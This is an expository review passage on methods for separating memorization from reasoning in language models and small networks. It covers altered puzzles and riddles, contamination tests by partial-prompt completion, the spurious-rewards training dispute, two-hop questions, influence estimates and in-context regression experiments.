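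*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes the problem 66 + 50 in base 7. One response gives 116, the base-10 sum. Others convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, add them to get 83, and convert back to 146, which is correct. Some sums can't distinguish recall of base-10 addition from calculation in the stated base. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column adds up to nine or more.

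### Common and rare versions of one procedure

Another approach is to compare versions of a task that need the same procedure but differ in how often they appear in training text. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv", and a shift of 13 turns it into "png". Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 2 is rare. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that comparing such shifts separates how complex a task is from how common it is. A model that counts along the alphabet letter by letter should find a shift of 2 easier, while one that depends on familiarity should do better with 13.

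McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded shift ciphers significantly better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. But GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents. Shifts of 1 and 3 also take fewer steps than 13, so the result could reflect both familiarity and counting.

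*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than earlier models in many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns. However, a frequency effect does not show that a model has stored the answers, because more practice with common shifts could also make a real decoding procedure more reliable on them.

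### New numbers in school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. They made 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, accuracy on the original problems was toward the high end of the range for the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and critics have since questioned how many of the other drops exceed chance. The study also compared accuracy without counting how often models gave the original answer to a changed problem, so it can't show how often they recalled an old answer.

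In a second test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

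The wrong answer, 185, counts against simple recall of answers, though people often cite it as evidence of memorization. The extra clause doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that ignored the clause and recalled the answer would be right. A narrow heuristic that turned every quantity in the text into an operation would produce 185.

Some newer models do well on altered school problems. When Zhao and colleagues reversed GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B's score went from 96.6% to 96.5% and Gemma3-27B's from 95.0% to 96.1%. But in *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that changing one phrase in an elementary problem could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. Robustness to one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

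### A memorization score

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what each person says. A program generated the puzzles, replaced a statement or part of one so that the solution changed, and computed the new solution. The researchers then measured memorization with this score:

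memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The *consistency ratio* is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, the ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score equals the share of all puzzles that the model solved only in their original form. The formula includes accuracy because a model that solves nothing has not memorized anything useful.

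The score counts every failure on a changed puzzle as a sign of memorization, so a model that reasons unreliably also gets a positive score. Suppose a model solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability p. Its score will be about p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.9 and reaches a maximum of 0.25 for p = 0.5. A score below 0.25 could therefore come from unreliable reasoning, but a score well above 0.25 needs another explanation, such as memorization or the changed puzzles being harder than the originals.

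Xie and colleagues further trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles. Scores were about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Scores were also higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Because the program altered both in the same way, this difference also points to memorization. Changing a puzzle's logic produced higher scores than rewording it. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, perhaps because the models kept assuming that knights tell the truth.

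The models also learned to solve new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from nearly none. As Llama3-8B trained longer, it failed altered versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved, but its memorization score still rose because it solved more of the training puzzles. A model with a high memorization score may therefore still be able to reason about the same kind of puzzle.

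*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, where they often reproduced solutions that no longer fit.

### Evidence from recent models

The riddle experiment provides some of the best recent evidence because Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model remembered the riddles. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions, with extended reasoning turned off. The models got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, so the altered riddles were not harder in general. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking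 for a trick that was no longer there.

The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text. When a model remembered a riddle better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. If the altered riddles were merely harder, remembering the originals better would not lower the odds of solving them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most altered riddles, while each of the other models kept looking for one on more than a third of them.

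Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both kinds of edit on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. They selected problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning, since such answers could come from memory or from calculation inside the network. They then changed one number or reworded the problem. These are the results in English for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters:

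| Measure | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a number change | 32% | 20% |
| Correct answer after rewording | 81% | 99% |

Both rows suggest that the model relied less on recall when it wrote out its reasoning. The old-answer rates are too high because about 10% of the number changes left the correct answer unchanged. If the model got all of those problems right, the true rates would be roughly 22% and 10%. Liu and colleagues also scored ten attempts per problem, which gives the old answer more chances to appear. They concluded that the models had memorized some answers but mostly recalculated, though this conclusion covers only the selected problems.

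The design also works with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models familiar images with a changed detail, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. Average accuracy was 17.05%. It rose by 21.09 points when the researchers removed the backgrounds, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the same design to the parts of objects, such as ears and wheels.

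### Writing an altered item

Suppose a model has probably seen this problem: "A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and then sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 33. A researcher could write three more problems:

- **Reworded:** "A baker had 6 boxes of 8 rolls and has sold 15 rolls. How many remain?"
- **Altered:** "A baker fills 7 boxes with 8 rolls each and then bakes 15 more rolls. How many rolls are there?"
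- **New setting:** "A gardener plants 7 rows of 8 tulips and then plants 15 more. How many tulips are there?"

| Problem | Correct answer | Recalled answer | Old template with the new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Reworded | 33 | 33 or a guess | 33 |
| Altered | 71 | 33 | 41 |
| New setting | 71 | A guess | No clear prediction |

The following steps guard against the problems that earlier studies ran into.

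1. Check that the model knows the original. Give it the opening words and see whether it can continue them. If the original is unfamiliar, a correct answer to the altered version says nothing about recall.
2. Change as few words as possible, then solve the altered problem independently. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which researchers had GPT-5 rewrite school problems and kept only those whose text and answer were consistent.
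3. Make sure that the old answer is now wrong. Fascendini and colleagues found that some altered riddles still had a valid trick answer, and they had to score the responses in two ways.
4. Give each hypothesis its own answer, here by changing both the number of boxes and what happens to the 15 rolls.
5. Keep the old answer out of the altered problem and its intermediate steps. If the baker now made 33 rolls in the morning, a model could answer 33 by copying.
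6. Ask separately whether the baker sells or bakes the 15 rolls. A model that gets this wrong has misread the problem, and its answer of 33 is weaker evidence of recall.
7. Compare the altered problem with the one in the new setting, which needs the same arithmetic. If the model solves the tulip problem and fails the baker problem, the arithmetic was not too hard. The rate at which it answers 33 to the tulip problem shows how often that number comes up by chance.
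8. Write many such sets and record every answer as new, old or other. A single accuracy score hides the difference between the last two, and a researcher needs all three counts to estimate how often the model recalls and how often it reasons.

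## Testing whether an answer was retrieved or worked out

Another way to separate retrieval from reasoning is to compare a model's answers with what it could have seen in training. A model can't retrieve the answer to a question first written after its training ended, and it can't work out an answer when the question is missing the necessary information.

### Completing a question from its opening

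In *partial-prompt completion*, a researcher gives a model the opening of a benchmark question, much as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles, and checks whether it reproduces the rest and gives the right answer. The researcher then repeats the test with questions published after the model's training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, and on Meta's Llama 3.1. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

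The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. A model that had never seen MATH-500 should rarely answer its shortened questions correctly, so the result is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the problems before. Newer questions may be harder to solve, but that should not make them harder to complete word for word.

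Some question endings are predictable, however. Given the first 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of those in MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of those in AIME 2025. Showing the model less of each question therefore makes a better test, and testing a second model helps show how many endings are easy to guess.

Completing a question shows the model memorized the question, but the model may still work out the answer. In the example above, Qwen wrote out a full chain of reasoning after recalling the problem. Failing to complete a question doesn't prove the model never saw it, because the training data may have contained a paraphrase or a translation. The comparison with newer questions also assumes that they are really new, but competition problems sometimes resemble older ones.

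### The dispute over random rewards

Partial-prompt completion became important in a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and the model becomes more likely to give rewarded answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. For Llama and OLMo2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers had little effect or lowered scores.

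A coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct, so the training must have drawn out something that Qwen already had. One hypothesis is that this was a useful way of reasoning, and the other is that it was memorized answers.

Shao and colleagues favored the explanation that the extra training drew on reasoning the model already had. Before that training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Its accuracy was 61% on responses with code and 28% on those without. Code became more common under every type of reward, and with random or wrong rewards it appeared in about 90% or more of responses. They then made the model start each response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score to 64.4% without the extra training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

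This is good evidence that code helps Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because the opening sentence could also prompt the model to recall solutions that contain code. Shao and colleagues report that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against simple recall of answers. But code isn't the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when they rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python.

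Results on newer problems further supported memorization. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Researchers also disagree about how random rewards can have any consistent effect. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change the probability of a token, typically to within 20% of its old value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which can never reach its upper limit because that limit would be 1.02. A token at 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6. Over many random updates, this *clipping* could favor whatever the model already tends to write, whether that is code or a memorized answer,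 so it is compatible with both hypotheses.

### Problems with no answers to remember

Wu and colleagues proposed a test for which the hypotheses predict different results. If random rewards draw out mathematical ability, they should also help on problems that the model can't have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

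With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small. When the researchers rewarded only wrong answers, performance collapsed. They concluded that memorized answers explained the gains on MATH-500.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, many of the answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers in the correct-reward condition. Random rewards were all or nothing, so the conditions differed in more than whether the reward was accurate. Second, the existing-reasoning hypothesis predicts a gain only on problems that suit the habit, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations.

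Wu and colleagues found another possible cause of the apparent gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the gain only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template, so that part could come from adapting to the format, without any change in reasoning or recall.

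Later studies disagree about how much memorization explains. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the partial-prompt test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. They looked at questions the model had answered wrongly at first and correctly later. After training, the model completed these questions better on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, as the memorization hypothesis predicts. They also found internal units they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the effect.

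Yan and colleagues assumed part of what they wanted to show, because they chose which benchmarks to treat as contaminated partly by how much scores rose, and they treated questions that went from wrong to right as leaked. They counted MinervaMath as contaminated, but in the earlier study by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 1 of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. Either the model's MinervaMath score rose for a reason other than memorization, or partial-prompt completion misses some memorization.

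Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argued that random rewards help strong models because most of their answers are already correct, so there are fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. They also disputed the role of clipping, since Qwen often improved without it. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards, before its training became unstable. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen, but this result is weak evidence against memorization because the original Llama and the stronger model both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

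*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that memorized answers are not the whole explanation. The researchers trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. With random rewards, one version's score rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of the runs produced most of this gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was unreliable, and across twelve versions from the same phase of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

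In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Accuracy never rose above 23% when they removed the instruction too. Because the training prompts contained no problems, they could not have cued stored answers to particular problems. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

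Testing a model on new problems rules out leaked answers, but not what Nwadike and colleagues call *task contamination*, in which the model has trained on examples from the same benchmark's training set. OLMo-2's large gains first appeared soon after its developers added task-focused data, so training on similar problems could have contributed to them.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed the dispute and called it open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Leaked answers may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't explain OLMo-2's gain on invented problems. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasize clipping and write that Qwen's gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards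 as a control. In the original experiment, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, so most of that gain did not depend on rewarding the right answers.

### Two-step questions

A question that combines two facts can test whether a model retrieves the final answer directly. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many documents, so the model could also answer from an association between the cities, without using Texas.

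Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training data, as well as questions that a model could guess from part of the wording or because the answer was common. They then measured how often a model answered the two-step question correctly when it knew both facts separately, so that a missing fact would not count as a failure to combine them.

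If models relied only on direct associations, they should do little better than guessing on the remaining questions. Without writing any steps, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The high rate for countries counts against direct association as the explanation for those questions. Models can still fail to combine two facts they know, as the low rate for years shows.

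Models did much better when they could write out the steps. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, but written steps let it record a partial result and continue from there. Once a model has written "Texas", it only needs to recall the capital of Texas. The written steps may not have produced the answer, though, so that needs a separate check.

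The test by Yang and colleagues depends on knowing which names appear together in training data, and companies seldom publish that data. A search of public text can miss a document that was in the model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *The Two-Hop Curse* by training models on invented facts, such as who a fictional person married and where that spouse was born. When the two facts were in separate documents, the models could combine them if they wrote out their reasoning, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

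The paper's 2025 revision reported that models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps. Success is strong evidence against a memorized association, because the invented fact appears nowhere else. Failure doesn't prove that a model can't combine facts in general, because it may learn a few invented facts less thoroughly than facts it has seen in many documents.

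Newer models are better at answering two-step questions without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got about 60% of the two-step questions right, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. A direct association between Tesla and radon, element 86, is unlikely, but Greenblatt could not check the models' training data for one.

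### Which training documents mattered

An *influence estimate* is a more direct way to connect an answer to training data. It approximates how much the probability of the answer would change if the model had given slightly more weight to one document during training. Retraining the model for every document would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the change from the finished model:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

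Here g(document) is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the document more likely, and g(answer) is the same for the answer. If the two directions are similar, training on the document makes the answer more likely. The matrix H measures how sharply the training error changes in each direction, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others.

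Retrieval and reasoning predict different patterns of influence. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the slope of the line between two points, then asks again with different points.

| Hypothesis | Most influential documents | Overlap between the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieved the answers | Contain the answers | Small |
| The model applied a learned procedure | Show how to calculate a slope | Large |

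Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and estimated the influence of documents totaling 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training data. The questions covered facts and simple mathematics, including slopes, arithmetic and linear equations.

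For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. Mathematical questions of the same type tended to share influential documents even when the numbers changed, and many of those documents showed a method, such as a formula or code. In the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions and about 7% of mathematical ones. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

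These results count against the hypothesis that the models retrieved their answers to the mathematical questions. The main weakness is that the researchers examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of what the models saw, so the answers could have been elsewhere in the training data. The shared documents are better evidence, because if the models had stored each answer separately, there would be no reason for the same documents to matter across questions. But this doesn't show that the models used a fully general procedure, since a template or a collection of narrow heuristics could also draw on the same documents.

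### Memorization within written reasoning

A model can also follow a sound procedure but write a wrong number at one step by repeating a memorized pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for such cases in OLMo 2, whose training data is open to search. For each token in a written solution, they took the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability at that point and checked whether the more probable ones also appeared more often in similar contexts in the training data.

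Three scores measure this correlation for different kinds of context. The *local* score uses the words immediately before the token, the *mid-range* score uses earlier parts of the model's response, and the *long-range* score uses words from the question. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the other two were 0.24 and 0.03. This suggests that the model wrote a common phrase instead of the result of its count.

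On ordinary school mathematics problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three scores will usually be highest even when all of them are low, so this result doesn't show that memorization caused 67% of the errors. In another example, Li and colleagues attributed a wrong number mainly to words in the question, although its local score was −0.19 and its mid-range score only 0.09.

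High scores helped to locate errors. In faulty steps of the school problems, the token with the highest score was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token chosen at random. Incorrect steps had higher scores than correct ones on versions with unusual numbers or formats, but lower scores on familiar problems. The same learned patterns may therefore help on familiar problems and cause errors on unusual ones.

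A high score can't show that a model retrieved a token, because the right token may also be the most common one. Separating these explanations requires cases where the right token and the most common one differ. If a model writes the correct number even though another is much more common in that context, that is evidence against the model simply following the most common local pattern. Writing the common but wrong number is evidence against careful calculation at that step. Neither result proves the cause, because Li and colleagues did not change how often the phrases appeared and retrain the model. Their method also needs a complete, searchable copy of the training data, and they knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, that provided one.

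## Training networks on data that leaves two rules open

A researcher who trains a network knows its training data and can choose examples that fit two rules equally well, so that the network gets a perfect score on them whichever rule it learns. The researcher then tests the network on inputs for which the two rules give different answers. The training data doesn't determine how the network answers these inputs, so its answers depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another.

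In a well-known case, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still got over the obstacles on the way, so the new levels were not too hard for it. This result counts against the hypothesis that the agent had learned to seek the coin, but it does not separate "run right" from "reach the wall at the end", because both goals still lead to the same behavior.

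### Forming English questions

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "do" or "can", to the front. "The newts do see my yak" becomes "Do the newts see my yak?" McCoy, Frank and Linzen built a test on this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). Every question in their training data fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and one that moves the auxiliary of the main verb. The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause with an auxiliary of its own:

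- **Statement:** The newts who can fly do see my yak.
- **Move the main auxiliary:** Do the newts who can fly see my yak?
- **Move the first auxiliary:** Can the newts who fly do see my yak?

The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged. The main auxiliary's position varied with the type of sentence, so a network could not find it just by counting words.

In an earlier version of the experiment, *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), only one of six network designs consistently learned to move the main auxiliary. Adding agreement between subjects and verbs, as in "the newt does" and "the newts do", made networks more likely to learn that rule. The 2020 paper added a second grammatical task. Building the tree structure of sentences into the network was the only design choice that consistently favored the grammatical rule on both tasks.

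Later work found an outcome that neither rule predicts. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained two kinds of network on speech addressed to children and compared six versions of each question, made by putting either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. Both networks most often favored the version with the first auxiliary at the front and the main one deleted. In the newt example, that version is "Can the newts who can fly see my yak?" A researcher who checked only the first word would have concluded that the networks moved the first auxiliary, but the rest of the sentence follows the other rule.

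### Rules and stored examples

A network can also fit its training data without a rule, by comparing new inputs with stored examples. Suppose it learns that red circles and red squares belong to category A, while blue circles belong to category B, and is then tested on a blue square. If the network has learned to classify by color, it will put the blue square in B.

The exemplar model from the category experiments predicts something else. The blue square differs in one feature from the blue circle and the red square, and in two from the red circle, so its similarities to them are s, s and s²:

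probability of B = s / (2s + s²) = 1 / (2 + s)

This probability is 0.43 when s is 0.3, and it never exceeds one half, so a network that reliably answers B seems to be using the rule. But the formula assumes that color and shape matter equally. If a color mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1 and a shape mismatch multiplies it by 0.5, the probability of B rises to 0.77, and the exemplar model favors B, as the rule does.

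A researcher can check for this in another experiment by training the network on red circles labeled A and blue squares labeled B, then showing it red squares and blue circles. Its answers show whether color or shape has more influence when both predict the category equally well. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues published a protocol that measures this preference separately from reliance on rules or examples, and they concluded that standard networks rely on examples. An answer of A for the blue square in the earlier experiment would not prove that a network relies on examples, since the rule "only blue circles are B" also gives A.

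Whether a network generalizes by rule or by similarity can depend on where it gets the information. Also in 2022, Stephanie Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They found that small transformers generalized mostly by rule from what they had learned in training, but mostly by similarity from examples in the prompt.

### Memorized tasks or a general method

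In *in-context learning*, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. The model may be recognizing a task from its training or working out a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a setting in which both hypotheses make exact numerical predictions.

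In the simplest version, each task is a line through the origin with slope w. The prompt gives pairs of x and y, where y is wx plus random noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x. During training, the slopes all come from a fixed list.

A *memorizer* assumes that the slope is on the list. It gives each stored slope wᵢ a weight pᵢ according to how well it fits the examples, then takes the average. With σ² as the variance of the noise:

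memorizer's slope = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / 2σ²)

A *generalizer* allows any slope, and assumes only that slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best method is then ridge regression, which fits a line and pulls its slope toward zero:

generalizer's slope = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the stored slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

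weight of +1 = exp(−(0.5 − 1)² / 0.5) = 0.607

weight of −1 = exp(−(0.5 + 1)² / 0.5) = 0.011

memorizer's slope = (0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96

generalizer's slope = 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

At x = 2, the memorizer predicts 1.93 and the generalizer predicts 0.80. Repeating the example narrows the gap only slightly. After ten observations of y = 0.5 at x = 1, the memorizer's slope is 1.00 and the generalizer's is 0.49. But if the prompt gave y = 1.25 at x = 1, both would estimate a slope of 1.00, so the test could not tell them apart.

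Raventós and colleagues used tasks in which w is a list of eight numbers, and gave the network up to 16 examples in each prompt. They varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of training sequences the same. One of their tests used new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks, on which the memorizer does badly.

| Tasks in training | Network's performance on the halfway tasks |
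|---|---|
| 32 | Matched the memorizer |
| 1,024 | Better than the memorizer, worse than ridge regression |
| 32,768 | Matched ridge regression |

The effect of further training also depended on the number of tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks generally brought the network's predictions closer to the memorizer's, while above the threshold it brought them closer to those of ridge regression. The result above the threshold is surprising because the memorizer has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so simply minimizing training error would have made the network a memorizer however many tasks it had seen.

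The researchers also considered whether the network had stored the training tasks but remembered them imprecisely. They built a memorizer with blurred memories and chose the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed it when the number of training tasks was moderate. Blurred memory therefore does not explain the network's success, but matching ridge regression does not prove that the network performs the same calculation.

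### From two algorithms to four

A network may use more than two methods. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A *Markov chain* generated each sequence, using a table that gave the probability of each symbol after the current one. The training data came from 4 to 2,048 such tables.

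They proposed four algorithms, which differ in what they count and in whether they use the stored tables:

| | Uses tables stored in training | Uses only the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Counts single symbols | Favors stored tables that produce similar symbol frequencies | Predicts symbols in proportion to their frequency |
| Counts pairs of symbols | Favors stored tables that make the observed pairs likely | Predicts what has usually followed the current symbol |

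The prompt A B A B A B A illustrates the difference between the rows, assuming that A and B are the only symbols. An algorithm that uses only the prompt and counts single symbols gives B a 3/7 (0.43) probability of coming next. For one that counts pairs, B has followed A three times out of three. With the small correction that Park and colleagues use, which adds one imaginary observation of each possible pair, this algorithm gives B a probability of 4/5 (0.80).

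Park and colleagues used a separate test for each distinction. First, they shuffled the prompt. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every symbol but destroys the information in the pairs, so it should affect only an algorithm that counts pairs. Second, they gave the network a sequence from a new table and compared its predictions with the training tables and with an equally large set of random tables. Predictions closer to the training tables than to the random ones suggest that the network draws on stored tables. The random set is needed as a control because, with enough tables, some will resemble the predictions by chance.

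All four algorithms appeared under some conditions. Networks trained on few tables relied on the tables they had stored, and networks trained on many relied on the prompt. A network trained on an intermediate number could start by using stored tables, switch to using only the prompt, and then slowly return to stored tables. A single test partway through training would have missed these changes.

A weighted average of the four algorithms matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. The researchers chose the weights using sequences from the training tables, then used the same weights to predict performance on new tables. These predictions captured both the improvement and the later decline, which is stronger evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose the weights. The match still does not show that the networks run four separate procedures and average them.

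In 2025, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, proposed an explanation for these changes. They modeled a network as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, with weights that depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. A memorizer becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, which favors the generalizer. Longer training makes fit matter more, which can eventually shift the average back toward the memorizer. The model predicted the networks' outputs throughout training without using their internal parameters.

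### Does an orbit predictor use Newton's laws?

Researchers can also *fine-tune* a network that already performs well, which means training it further on a small new data set. How it generalizes from the new data may reveal what it learned before. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with a transformer that predicted planetary orbits. After training on 10 million simulated sequences, it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

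Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their future motion. A network that relies on these variables should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 such quantities and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the variables directly. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

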